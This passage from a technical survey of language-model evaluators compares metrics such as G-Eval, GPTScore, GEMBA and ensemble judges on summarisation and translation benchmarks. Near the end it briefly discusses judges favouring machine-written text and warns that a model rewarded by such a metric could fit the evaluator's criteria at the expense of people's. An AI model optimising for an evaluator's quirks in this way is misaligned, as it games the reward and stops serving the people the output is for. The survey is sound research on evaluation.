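Four of the five claims have support, so the score is 0.80. But the same sentence, with the same mistake, can get a different score depending on how one splits it into claims. If the place and year of birth form one claim, three of four claims have support and the score is 0.75. If "designed a bridge" and "the bridge is in Vejle" are separate claims, five of six have support and the score is 0.83. This matters most when comparing systems with different styles, because a splitter may split dense sentences differently from plain ones.

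The share also doesn't measure what the text leaves out. Deleting the claim about the bridge raises the score to 1.00, and so does deleting everything except the place of birth. A true claim that is missing from the knowledge source counts against the text just as a false one does.

A small average error against human checking doesn't show that the model judges individual claims well. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 10% of true claims and wrongly accepts 40% of false ones. For a text in which 80% of the claims are true, it estimates the share of true claims as 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, which is correct even though it misjudges 16% of the claims. For a text in which half of the claims are true, its estimate is 0.65. The two kinds of mistake cancel only when they are equally common, and the scores of good and bad texts differ less than they should. An evaluator of this kind therefore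 needs testing on individual claims, and on texts with many errors as well as few.

The number of calls rises with the length of the text. If each check takes its own call, the biography needs five calls after the split, and a text with 40 claims needs 40. An error list for the same text takes one call.

### Past mistakes as worked examples

ALLURE tries to improve the evaluator by using its own mistakes. GPT-4 rates texts whose correct scores are known, and ALLURE adds the texts it misjudged to the prompt as worked examples for the next round. The output can remain an ordinary rating, so each text still takes one call, though with a longer prompt. ALLURE's examples show the model where its judgement differs from the correct scores, whereas ICE's mainly show how people spread their scores.

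Ohi and colleagues chose examples in much the same way to reduce likelihood bias. However, in some of the cases where human and model scores differ most, the human score is the wrong one, and the prompt then teaches the model to repeat the rater's mistake. Having several people rate the examples would reduce this risk but require more of the human work that the metric is meant to save.

### Groups of evaluators

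The four ensemble metrics in the survey by Li and colleagues differ in who takes part and whether the evaluators see each other's answers.

| Metric | Evaluators | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| DRPE | GPT-3 in several roles | Each role compares the summary with a reference, on subjective and objective qualities |
| ChatEval | ChatGPT or GPT-4, with different role prompts | They debate the text, under one of several rules for who speaks to whom |
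| WideDeep | ChatGPT in several roles | The roles form layers, and later layers build on earlier ones |
| PRD (peer rank and discussion) | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude, Bard and Vicuna | They compare pairs of responses, then discuss their choices |

Li and colleagues' comparison of metrics by their correlation with human ratings includes none of the four. Whether a group should beat one evaluator asked several times depends on how far its members make the same mistakes. Suppose that each evaluator's score has an error with variance 1, and that the errors of any two evaluators have correlation r. The average of k scores then has an error variance of

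r + (1 − r)/k

With r = 0.5, three evaluators reduce the variance to 0.67 and ten reduce it to 0.55, but it can't fall below 0.5 however many are added. With r = 0.2, three evaluators reduce it to 0.47. A few evaluators with different weaknesses therefore work better than many with the same ones. Asking one model repeatedly removes the randomness in its answers but not its fixed preferences. Giving it roles helps further only if the roles change which mistakes it makes, and a model told to be a critic and then a journalist has the same knowledge both times. PRD's mix of models is more likely to make different mistakes.

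The FairEval experiment on position bias is a small test of this idea. Splitting GPT-4's six explanations between the two orders worked better than taking all six in one order, but the difference was about one question out of 80.

*GEMBA V2* (Junczys-Dowmunt, 2025) uses a single model, GPT-4.1 mini, to list the errors in each translation ten times. A program turns each list into a score, with error weights of 25, 5 and 1, or 0.1 for minor punctuation errors. It then discards scores more than two standard deviations from the rest and takes a rank-weighted average of the others. GEMBA V2 had the highest average correlation with human scores on the 2024 WMT data.

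In Metzger's study of translations from Pali, a panel of models stronger than the translators gave the best warnings of errors. Judges of the same class as the translators were clearly worse, even though no model scored its own output. Metzger concludes that the warnings depend on the judge being stronger than the system under test, not on the GEMBA prompt alone.

Discussion can also reduce the benefit of a group. If evaluators read each other's answers before settling on their own, their errors become more alike, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between evaluators who worked separately, as with the second round of SummEval's expert ratings. Discussion is useful when one evaluator notices a fault that the others missed and can point to it in the text. It also takes more computation, since three evaluators who each speak twice need six calls per text, and each call must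 include everything said so far. Five models that compare ten responses pair by pair need 225 calls before any discussion.

Combining evaluators doesn't cancel a preference they all share. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Proietti, Popel and colleagues, 2025) ranked systems by combining two model judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, with trained metrics. The paper warned that this ranking may favour systems that generate several translations and use an automatic metric to choose among them. Human ratings later replaced the preliminary ranking.

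### Which of these still compete

The 2025 WMT evaluation task tested error lists alongside single ratings from twelve general models. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports the results below, averaged over the 14 language pairs with references. The score for systems is higher when a metric's certainty that one system is better than another matches that of the human raters. The score for single translations is the tie-adjusted accuracy that Lu and colleagues also used.

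| Metric | Backbone | Method | Systems | Single translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | One rating | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER, with reference | o3 | Rating by a reasoning model | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| GEMBA V2 | GPT-4.1 mini | Ten error lists | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B | One rating | 0.790 | 0.368 |
| chrF | None | Overlap of letter sequences with a reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
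| Q_MQM | Qwen 3 | Error list | 0.736 | 0.399 |
| MetricX-25 | Gemma 3 12B | Trained on human scores | 0.711 | 0.530 |

GEMBA V2 did better than a single rating from the larger GPT-4.1 on individual translations but worse on whole systems. The Qwen models show the same pattern, although the Q_MQM model may be a different size from the one that gave single ratings. This pattern fits the use of an error list, which should break ties between individual translations, and those ties matter little when ranking whole systems. But GEMBA V2 also used ten calls, so the results don't show how much of its lead on individual translations comes from the list rather than the repetition. On the two language pairs without references, English–Italian and English–Maasai, it beat GPT-4.1's ratings on both measures, with 0.764 against 0.725 for systems and 0.512 against 0.496 for individual translations.

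These numbers should be read with caution, because chrF, a simple count of shared letter sequences, did better on single translations than any model in the table. Lavie and colleagues call the strength of such metrics surprising and have no firm explanation for it. The source texts were fewer, longer and harder than in earlier years. A metric given only the translation, without the source or a reference, scored 0.494 on single translations, slightly above GPT-4.1's 0.489. A model's rating of one difficult paragraph therefore added little to what one could guess from the wording of the translation.

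All of these methods have trouble with long texts. *Nvidia-Nemo's WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submission* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared language-model judges with a trained metric applied sentence by sentence, and found the trained metric more reliable across languages on the 2023 and 2024 data. In the 2025 results, the submission's sentence-by-sentence metric scored higher than Q_MQM on single translations (0.509 to 0.399) but lower on systems (0.654 to 0.736).

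The error lists were also less accurate than the scores might suggest. In a separate part of the 2025 task, metrics had to mark the exact position and severity of each error, and Lavie and colleagues found large gaps between the metrics and human annotators. An error count can still rank translations if the model reports more errors, real or false, in the worse ones, but a translator who wants to know what to correct needs the errors to be real. Later designs try to remove false errors. Kim and colleagues describe MQM-APE, which corrects each reported error and discards the error if the correction doesn't improve the translation.

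Human evaluation has meanwhile moved away from scoring translations only by counting errors. For 14 of the 16 language pairs in 2025, annotators marked errors without naming their type and then chose a score from 0 to 100 for the translation. A metric that imitates this procedure would have the model list errors and then choose a score itself, much like Chiang and Lee's test in which models analyzed summaries before rating them.

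An entry in the 2026 task dropped the error list to save money. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) tested six kinds of prompt on data from earlier years and kept those that best separated good translations from bad. Among prompts that performed about equally well, it chose the cheapest and fastest. The chosen prompt has GPT-5.4, with reasoning off, score each translation without naming errors or giving reasons, in batches of up to 20. Scoring the whole 2026 test set took 68.2 million input tokens and 10.7 million output tokens. The paper doesn't describe the rejected prompts and was written before the official results, so it is only modest evidence that a strong model no longer needs the list.

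| Metric | Calls for a document of ten segments |
|---|---|
| Pterodactyl | 1 |
| GEMBA, one rating per segment | 10 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 10, each with three worked examples |
| EAPrompt | 20, or 10 if a program counts the errors |
| FACET | 21 |
| GEMBA V2 | 100 |

A call that produces an error list also takes more compute than one that produces a number, since EAPrompt allows up to 256 tokens for the list and a rating takes only a few. GEMBA V2 offsets some of this by using a small model. Small models may also be enough for other kinds of evaluation. The findings of the 2026 task, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), are subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators".

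## How much depends on the backbone

G-Eval's lead over GPTScore on SummEval could come from a better scoring protocol or a better backbone model. The table shows rank correlation with human ratings, averaged over the four aspects. For G-Eval, it uses corrected averages instead of the 0.401 and 0.514 printed in the paper.

| Protocol | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPTScore | 0.417 (probable backbone) | – |
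| G-Eval | 0.409 | 0.523 |

G-Eval was ahead of GPTScore only when it ran on GPT-4. Liu and colleagues don't name the backbone in their GPTScore row, but it was most likely text-davinci-003. They probably copied the row from the GPTScore paper by Fu and colleagues, because both omit Kendall's τ. The row's scores for the four aspects don't match that paper's scores for the mid-sized GPT-3 models, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001, and text-davinci-003 was the better of the two largest GPT-3 models on summaries.

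If the backbone was text-davinci-003, the two protocols performed equally well on the same model, and the gain of about 0.11 came with GPT-4. The cell for GPTScore with GPT-4 is empty because GPTScore needs the probabilities of the text under evaluation, which OpenAI didn't supply for GPT-4. The comparison therefore can't show whether GPTScore would have gained as much from the better model.

The gap of 0.008 between the protocols is also too small to mean anything, because the two papers differ by more than that on metrics they share. BERTScore's correlation on consistency is 0.110 in one paper and 0.197 in the other. The version of BARTScore fine-tuned on news summaries, which needs no reference here, differs between the papers by 0.023 to 0.025 on three of the four aspects.

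The effect of the backbone also varied between benchmarks. On Topical-Chat, G-Eval did equally well with text-davinci-003 and GPT-4, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the benchmark is easy. On QAGS, which tests factual consistency, G-Eval performed poorly with text-davinci-003 but beat all the earlier metrics on average with GPT-4.

### Text probability on small and large models

Fu and colleagues ran GPTScore on 19 models, so backbones can be compared within one study. The table shows selected results for prompts that include an instruction. The SummEval column averages the four aspects. The XSum column gives Pearson's r for factuality, and the other columns give rank correlations.

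| Backbone | Parameters | SummEval | NEWSROOM, coherence | XSum, factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-small | 80 million | 0.340 | 0.692 | 0.151 |
| OPT-350M | 350 million | 0.333 | 0.715 | 0.133 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 770 million | 0.411 | 0.691 | 0.288 |
| text-babbage-001 | 1.3 billion | 0.398 | 0.729 | 0.142 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.7 billion | 0.389 | 0.719 | 0.199 |
| text-curie-001 | 6.7 billion | 0.397 | 0.728 | 0.221 |
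| text-davinci-003 | 175 billion | 0.417 (probable) | 0.731 | 0.220 |

Backbone size mattered surprisingly little. FLAN-T5-large came within 0.006 of a model more than 200 times its size on SummEval and beat it on XSum. On NEWSROOM, all 19 models scored between 0.690 and 0.736 for coherence, and the best of them was OPT-1.3B. Size did help at the small end, where GPT-3 family scores on XSum rose from 0.092 with the smallest model to 0.221 with text-curie-001, then levelled off.

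Fu and colleagues also report that three small models with instructions, OPT-350M, FLAN-T5-small and FLAN-T5-base, beat the fine-tuned BARTScore on consistency. In their table, the two FLAN-T5 models do beat it, at 0.380 and 0.372 against BARTScore's 0.358, but OPT-350M reaches only 0.355. BARTScore is also an easy baseline to beat, because it was fine-tuned to write summaries, not to match human ratings.

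For translation, text-curie-001 did as well as the two 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt had no worked examples. Its correlation with overall quality was 0.348, against 0.326 for text-davinci-001 and 0.328 for text-davinci-003. With twelve examples, text-davinci-001 rose to 0.391, while the other two hardly changed. Fu and colleagues recommend text-curie-001 for translation because it was much cheaper.

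### The newer model was worse on dialogue

The two largest GPT-3 models, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-003, have the same number of parameters but different training. OpenAI tuned text-davinci-003 on human feedback. Its average rank correlation was higher than text-davinci-001's on summaries and lower on dialogue.

| Backbone | Whole conversations | Single replies |
|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 0.253 | 0.161 |
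| text-babbage-001 | 0.213 | 0.099 |
| text-curie-001 | 0.286 | 0.254 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.543 | 0.383 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.135 | 0.328 |

On whole conversations, text-davinci-003 did worse than a model with 350 million parameters, and its correlation was negative for two of the ten qualities. In the table, text-davinci-001 leads by 5.5 points on single replies and 40.8 on whole conversations, but the paper's text swaps the two figures.

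Fu and colleagues do not identify the cause. One possibility is the dialogue prompt, which lists "(a) Yes. (b) No." as the options, while the metric scores the probability of "Yes". A model that tends to begin its answer with the label "(a)" would give "Yes" almost no probability, and any remaining differences would be close to noise.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found this fault in lm-polygraph, a widely available software library that estimates how likely a model's answer is to be correct. Its default method offers "(A) True" and "(B) False" and reads the probability of "True". For three Qwen3 models, the most probable token was the start of a label, "(A)" or "(B)", on at least 463 of 500 trivia questions. "True" and "False" together had a median probability of no more than 0.00000005, and the scores separated right answers from wrong ones worse than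 chance. When Guo and colleagues started the model's reply for it and compared the probabilities of the two labels, the AUC rose to 0.868.

We don't know whether text-davinci-003 behaved this way on the dialogue prompts. But the library's failure shows that a metric can return plausible numbers while measuring almost nothing when its protocol doesn't suit the backbone.

### Ratings need a more capable model

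GEMBA prompts the model for a score in words or digits, and its results depended far more on the backbone. Kocmi and Federmann tested four prompts, each with and without a reference translation. For each model, the table summarises the eight results as the share of pairs of translation systems that the model ranked in the same order as people did. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Backbone | Average | Lowest | Highest |
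|---|---|---|---|
| text-babbage-001 | 48.4% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| text-curie-001 | 48.2% | 37.2% | 61.7% |
| text-davinci-002 | 83.0% | 78.1% | 88.3% |
| text-chat-davinci-002 | 83.6% | 81.0% | 87.2% |
| text-davinci-003 | 84.4% | 78.8% | 88.0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 83.3% | 62.0% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4 | 89.5% | 87.6% | 91.2% |

GPT-2 and Ada are missing because they gave no usable answers. Babbage and Curie gave the right kind of answer, but their scores were about as good as guesses. The prompt mattered least for GPT-4, whose best and worst prompts were 3.6 points apart. It mattered most for gpt-3.5-turbo, because of one very poor result with a prompt that used quality labels and no reference.

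Text-curie-001 ranked translation systems no better than chance when GEMBA prompted it for ratings, but it did as well as the largest GPT-3 models when GPTScore used its probabilities to score translations. The two tests used different data, and GEMBA ranked whole systems while GPTScore ranked single translations, but these differences probably don't explain such a large contrast. A language model can evidently assign high probability to good translations before it can rate them sensibly.

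Reference translations partly made up for a weaker backbone. On single translations, text-davinci-003 averaged a Kendall's τ of 0.34 with a reference and 0.24 without one, while GPT-4 averaged 0.37 in both cases. A reference turns the task into a comparison of two texts in one language, which may be easier for a weaker model than judging a translation against its source.

Kocmi and Federmann conclude that only GPT-3.5 and larger models can assess translation quality. However, their test can't separate the effect of size from that of training, because it left out text-davinci-001, which has 175 billion parameters but less of the later instruction training. More recent results point to training. In *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) ran the error-list version of GEMBA on translations from the 2023 WMT data. Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger than text-curie-001,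 ordered 91.6% of system pairs correctly, compared with 90.4% for DeepSeek V3, which has 685 billion parameters.

### One protocol on six sizes of model

The cleanest test of the backbone keeps everything else fixed. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) rated all 1,600 SummEval summaries with six sizes of Qwen2.5. Every model received the same prompt, based on G-Eval's criteria, and the score was the expected rating. The table gives Pearson's r over the pooled summaries, averaged over the four aspects.

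| Backbone size | Agreement with the three experts | Agreement with the five crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.133 | 0.031 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.405 | 0.019 |
| 3 billion | 0.321 | 0.052 |
| 7 billion | 0.484 | 0.053 |
| 14 billion | 0.489 | 0.035 |
| 32 billion | 0.550 | 0.039 |
| One person against the rest of the panel | 0.761 | 0.622 |

Agreement with the experts quadrupled from the smallest model to the largest, though most of the gain came between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model did worse than the 1.5-billion one, which Narayanan attributes to sensitivity to the prompt. Even the largest model agreed with the experts less than an expert agreed with the other two, but the experts had seen each other's scores before their final round.

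Agreement with the crowd workers never rose above 0.073 on any aspect with any model. The workers agreed fairly well with each other, so their ratings weren't random. Their ratings varied mainly with the article, and the system that wrote the summary explained only about 1% of the variation, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts' ratings. The average of the three experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the model did. A larger backbone therefore improved agreement with the experts but had no effect on agreement with the crowd workers, who had received the same instructions.

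Differences between systems explained 39.5% of the variation in the 32-billion-parameter model's scores, averaged over the aspects, compared with 26.5% for the experts' scores. Part of this came from summary length, which differs between systems, because the model's ratings varied with length. Removing the effect of length reduced the model's share only to 36.9%, so most of the dependence has another source.

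### What newer and stronger models add

Some small open models now come close to G-Eval's well-known results. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters rate SummEval summaries from 1 to 5. The best, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, reached a rank correlation of 0.520. G-Eval reached 0.523 with GPT-4, but the two figures were calculated differently. Laddha and colleagues compared the scores over the whole set of summaries, while Liu and colleagues did so within each article and then averaged. As noted earlier, the two methods can give quite different results for the same ratings.

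The 16 models also judged whether answers to mathematics, science and reasoning questions were correct. Their accuracy on that task correlated strongly with their agreement on SummEval (r = 0.84), which suggests that a backbone's usefulness for rating summaries depends in good part on its general ability. This ability transferred less well to MT-Bench conversations, where Phi-4 ranked ninth, but the reference scores there came from two much larger models, not human raters.

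Metzger's study of Pali translation used the same GEMBA prompt with two panels of current models. The panel described earlier (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) detected major errors with an AUC of 0.924 against the hand labels. A weaker panel, drawn from DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.6, reached 0.789. Its 50 lowest-scored translations contained 33 major errors, compared with 43 for the stronger panel.

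The difference comes from the models, but its exact size is less certain because Metzger chose the hand-labelled translations partly by the stronger panel's scores and partly for disagreement between the panels. On the broader sample of 3,000 translations, which the stronger models had labelled themselves, the AUCs were 0.970 and 0.885.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Larionov and colleagues tested whether this helps with evaluation by comparing reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. DeepSeek-R1 is DeepSeek V3 with further training to reason, and the "R1" versions of Llama and Qwen were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. All the models evaluated summaries with G-Eval's prompts and translations with GEMBA's error-list prompt.

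The table gives the direct model's result before the reasoning model's. The SummEval and Eval4NLP results are Kendall's τ with human ratings, and the translation results are Pearson's r. The human ratings for Eval4NLP are not public, so the models can't have learned them in training.

| Direct model, reasoning model | SummEval | Eval4NLP | English–German translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.399, 0.351 | 0.630, 0.583 | 0.490, 0.364 |
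| Llama 3.3 70B, R1 Llama 70B | 0.375, 0.315 | 0.624, 0.556 | 0.590, 0.421 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, R1 Qwen 32B | 0.393, 0.355 | 0.619, 0.564 | 0.521, 0.388 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, R1 Llama 8B | 0.228, 0.174 | 0.488, 0.368 | 0.476, 0.310 |
| GPT-4o mini, o3-mini (high effort) | 0.346, 0.337 | 0.634, 0.644 | 0.410, 0.577 |

Reasoning made the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models worse in every column. Only o3-mini clearly improved, and only on translation. Its comparison with GPT-4o mini is approximate, because OpenAI hasn't confirmed that GPT-4o mini is the closest model to o3-mini. Laddha and colleagues found a similar pattern on SummEval, where Phi-4 (0.520) beat its two reasoning versions (0.489 and 0.479).

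The averages hide large differences between aspects. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.565 on consistency, against 0.331 for V3, but only 0.157 on fluency, against 0.356 for V3. A possible explanation is that checking a summary against its article takes several steps, while fluency is apparent at once. R1 Qwen 32B also did better than Qwen2.5 32B on consistency (0.540 against 0.449) and worse on fluency (0.281 against 0.348). The Llama pairs and o3-mini don't fit that explanation. At high effort, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o mini on consistency (0.242 against 0.430) but much better on coherence (0.482 against 0.321).

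Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort made almost no difference on summaries, where its average was 0.335 at low effort, 0.333 at medium and 0.337 at high. On English–German translation, the average rose from 0.471 to 0.577 with more effort, which may be because listing errors gives a model more to work through than giving a single rating. Most of the reasoning models also wrote longer chains of thought about texts they scored low, so the length of a chain partly reflected the faults the model had found.

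None of these models reached the average τ of 0.42 that the G-Eval paper's results imply for GPT-4 in 2023. The results come from different papers, and GPT-4's scores were averages of 20 answers. Still, they provide no evidence that agreement with SummEval's experts rises steadily as backbones improve in other ways.

### What each protocol needs from the provider

The choice of protocol limits the choice of backbone, because the protocols need different things from the company that runs the model.

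| Protocol | What the provider must return | What to do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Text probability | The probability of every token in a text that the user supplies | Use an open model |
| Expected rating | The probabilities of the possible ratings at one position in the answer | Sample many answers and average |
| Single rating, error list | Only the answer | – |
| Pairwise comparison | Only the answer, though probabilities help with close pairs | Repeat the comparison in both orders |

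The probability of a text is far too small to estimate by sampling. A 60-token summary with an average log probability of −0.8 per token has a probability of e⁻⁴⁸, or about 1 in 7 × 10²⁰, so one would have to sample about that many summaries to expect to see it once.

If a provider returns the most probable next tokens, users can compute GPTScore more slowly, one token at a time. They request the probability of the text's first token, then supply that token as the start of the model's reply and request the probability of the second, so a 60-token text takes 60 calls. This works only if the provider lets users begin the model's reply. It also fails on unexpected words, which are missing from a list of the five most probable tokens and lower a GPTScore the most.

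Access to the probabilities doesn't guarantee that they are useful. Guo and colleagues applied G-Eval's scoring to seven open models and found that the most probable token at the scored position was never an allowed rating in 44,800 cases. The weighted average still produces a number because it rescales the ratings' probabilities, however small they are. In Narayanan's study, by contrast, the five digits always held at least 99.97% of the probability, probably because the prompt ended by asking for a single digit. Before trusting an expected rating, one should therefore check the total probability the model originally gave the ratings.

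### Rerunning the published results

OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 and the other GPT-3 models in these comparisons in January 2024. Nobody outside the company can rerun G-Eval's cheaper version, the GPT-3 results for GPTScore or most of GEMBA's comparison between models. The other 14 GPTScore backbones have public weights, so those results can still be reproduced, including the FLAN-T5 ones, which were nearly as good as GPT-3's on summaries. The only open model that Kocmi and Federmann tried for GEMBA was GPT-2, which didn't work.

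A name such as "gpt-4" may not identify the exact model, because the version can change silently, which Laddha and colleagues list among the drawbacks of closed judges. Exact reproduction then depends on saved outputs. Kocmi and Federmann published all of their scores, and Chiang and Lee could recalculate G-Eval's correlations only because the GPT-4 answers were public.

The SummEval benchmark's official download was no longer publicly accessible as of 30 August 2026, according to Narayanan, who used a copy from another project and checked it against published agreement figures. Other copies differ from the original. One contains only the average score for each summary, without the individual raters' scores. Another has 1,700 summaries from 17 systems instead of the original 1,600 from 16, so a correlation computed on it would differ from G-Eval's even if the metric were identical.

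### Preference for machine-written text

A backbone may also favour text like its own. Liu and colleagues tested this with the news summaries mentioned earlier, which annotators had compared in pairs, one by a freelance writer and one by text-davinci-003. They grouped the pairs by whether annotators preferred the human summary, preferred the machine's or rated the two equally, and then had G-Eval with GPT-4 score every summary.

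GPT-4 gave the machine summaries a higher average score in all three groups, including the one where people preferred the human summaries. The gaps were small, with all the averages between about 3.75 and 4 on the five-point scale. GPT-4 did agree with the annotators to some extent, since it scored human summaries higher when people preferred them than when people didn't.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that summaries of this quality are hard to judge, and the annotators hardly agreed with each other. The second is that a model might use the same criteria for a good summary when it writes and when it evaluates. The low agreement weakens the result, because if the annotators' choices were close to random, the three groups contained similar summaries, and people's preference for the human text in one group is poor evidence that it was better.

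The experiment also had only one evaluator, so it can't separate a preference for the family's style from a real difference in quality. A second evaluator from a different family would make this possible. Suppose an evaluator from family X rates X's texts 0.3 higher than Y's, and an evaluator from family Y rates Y's texts 0.1 higher than X's. If both favour their own family by the same amount b, and X's texts are better by q, then q + b = 0.3 and q − b = −0.1, so X's texts are better by 0.1 and each evaluator adds 0.2 for its own family. Human ratings can replace the second evaluator, but only if people agree with each other.

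A 2024 study of self-preference found that judges gave higher scores to predictable text whether or not they had written it, which suggests that familiarity matters more than authorship. An evaluator from a different company might then have the same preference, since models trained on similar text would find similar wording predictable.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) used both people and model judges to compare human summaries with those written by five models. Both found significant differences between human and machine text in informativeness and faithfulness for all five models, but they disagreed on coherence for four of the five. The result suggests that model judges agree with people more about the content of machine-written text than about its structure, though significance tests don't measure the size of a bias.

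The preference matters most when the score is used to train a model. Liu and colleagues warn that a model rewarded by such a metric could fit the evaluator's criteria at the expense of people's. Rewarding a model with scores from a model in its own family would reinforce the habits that the evaluator overrates.

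## What the aspects mean and whether metrics tell them apart

An aspect such as coherence or consistency means whatever the prompt describes, and the wording differs between metrics, which the comparisons so far have ignored. The table shows how the G-Eval and GPTScore prompts describe aspects under nine common names. Liu and colleagues published only some of G-Eval's prompts, so several entries in its column follow Chiang and Lee, who rebuilt the missing ones from the instructions for human raters.

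| Aspect | G-Eval | GPTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Summaries: the sentences form a well-organised whole. Dialogue: the reply continues the conversation and stays on topic | Summaries: "coherent". Conversations: coherent, with a good flow |
| Fluency | Each sentence is well written and grammatical | "Fluent and grammatical" |
| Relevance | The summary contains only the important information | Summaries: "relevant", with "consistent details". Replies: relevant to the conversation |
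| Informativeness | – | Summaries: captures the key points. Conversations: informative throughout |
| Consistency | The article supports every statement | Summaries: "factually consistent". Conversations: the AI's information stays consistent throughout |
| Factuality | – | Summaries: "consistent facts" |
| Groundedness | The reply uses the supplied fact | – |
| Engagingness | The reply is interesting, not dull | Engaging, with a separate question for "interesting" |
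| Naturalness | The reply reads naturally | Sentences written from data: "human-like and natural" |

G-Eval's prompts judge a summary's coherence from the summary alone, but a reply's coherence by how it relates to the conversation. A perfectly organised reply that changes the subject therefore gets the lowest mark for coherence.

Some aspects also overlap by definition. In G-Eval, a reply can earn the top mark for engagingness by presenting an interesting fact. Topical-Chat supplies such a fact with every conversation, so a reply that uses it can score higher on both engagingness and groundedness. The overlap is greater in GPTScore's data-to-text prompts. The informativeness prompt is about preserving key information, the naturalness prompt is about being human-like and natural, and the fluency prompt covers both without mentioning fluency.

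### One summary, several verdicts

Suppose an article reports that rain held up a football match for two hours, and that the home side then won 2–1 with two goals from its captain. A model writes a summary that gets only the length of the delay wrong: "Rain delayed the match by three hours. When play resumed, the home side won 2–1, thanks to two goals from its captain."

| Wording | Verdict on the summary |
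|---|---|
| Fluency (both metrics) | Good |
| Coherence (both metrics) | Good |
| Informativeness (GPTScore) | Good, since the key points are there |
| Relevance (G-Eval) | Good, since it selects the important events |
| Relevance (GPTScore's prompt) | Doubtful, since one detail is not consistent with the article |
| Consistency (GPTScore's definition) | Good, since the summary doesn't contradict itself |
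| Consistency (G-Eval) | Faulty |
| Factuality (GPTScore) | Faulty |

The two verdicts on consistency conflict because the word is used in two senses. Fu and colleagues define it as whether a text is "consistent in the information it provides", which suits a conversation, where a speaker may contradict an earlier remark. In SummEval, consistency means agreement with the article. GPTScore's prompt for summaries departs from its own definition and uses the phrase "factually consistent summary", which is SummEval's sense. For summaries, its consistency and factuality prompts are therefore almost the same.

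Neither sense concerns whether a claim is actually true. If the newspaper had misprinted the delay and it really lasted three hours, the summary would be true but unfaithful to its source. FActScore, which checks claims against a knowledge source, could then accept the sentence that G-Eval should penalise.

The same fault in a dialogue reply would be hard to score for groundedness, because the reconstructed criteria give 0 to a reply that doesn't mention the supplied fact and 1 to a reply that uses it well. A reply that mentions the delay but gets its length wrong fits neither description.

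GPTScore's "understandability" also has two meanings. It refers to whether the AI's responses are understandable when single replies are scored, and to whether the AI seems to understand the human when whole conversations are scored. An AI could easily do well on one and poorly on the other.

### Why the lists follow the benchmarks

Developers can write a prompt for any quality, but they can test it only where people have already rated that quality. Lists of aspects therefore tend to copy the benchmarks. G-Eval's seven aspects are the four from SummEval and the four from Topical-Chat, with coherence in both. The wording also comes from the benchmarks, and G-Eval's criteria for consistency and relevance still mention what "annotators" had to penalise, although a model now applies them.

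GPTScore's 22 aspects are also a total across tasks. The dialogue data supply 17, counting understandability once. The summary datasets add factuality and semantic coverage (how much of a reference's content the summary includes), translation adds accuracy and overall quality, and data-to-text adds naturalness. The paper's list of definitions omits naturalness, so it has only 21 entries.

Labels in a results table can also differ from what the benchmark's ratings measure. Fu and colleagues label one column of NEWSROOM results "CON", for consistency, although they describe the dataset as having ratings for informativeness and none for consistency. They label the column for the XSum half of QAGS as coverage, although that dataset tests factuality. A reader who compared metrics by column heading would be comparing different qualities.

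GEMBA's 0–100 prompt gives a translation one overall score rather than a score for each aspect. The score combines accuracy and fluency, so a smooth mistranslation and a clumsy but accurate version could both get 60. This is reasonable for ranking translation systems, which is what WMT's human scores are for, but it doesn't show a developer which problem to fix.

The benchmark can also determine the scoring protocol. Gao and colleagues note that researchers use yes/no questions mostly when the human labels are binary, as they often are for faithfulness.

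### Factual consistency

The choice of backbone mattered most for G-Eval on QAGS, a benchmark of human judgements on whether summaries are faithful to their articles. The table gives Spearman's ρ.

| Metric | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.680 | 0.159 | 0.420 |
| UniEval (trained) | 0.662 | 0.488 | 0.575 |
| G-Eval, text-davinci-003 | 0.516 | 0.406 | 0.461 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.685 | 0.537 | 0.611 |

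On the CNN and Daily Mail half, G-Eval with GPT-4 was level with BARTScore, but BARTScore was ahead on Pearson's r (0.735 against 0.631). GPT-4's advantage came from the freer XSum summaries. With text-davinci-003, G-Eval did worse than UniEval on both halves. The gap between the two backbones was 0.150, compared with an average of about 0.114 on SummEval.

The prompt behind these results gives the article and the summary, then ends with the question "Does the summary contain factual inconsistency?" instead of asking for G-Eval's usual rating from 1 to 5. It contains no evaluation steps. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they turn a yes or no into a score. The obvious method is to use the probability of "No", since "Yes" means that the summary is faulty. If so, the protocol is closer to GPTScore's dialogue questions than to the coherence prompt, and the result for QAGS is weak evidence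 about G-Eval's evaluation steps or rating scale.

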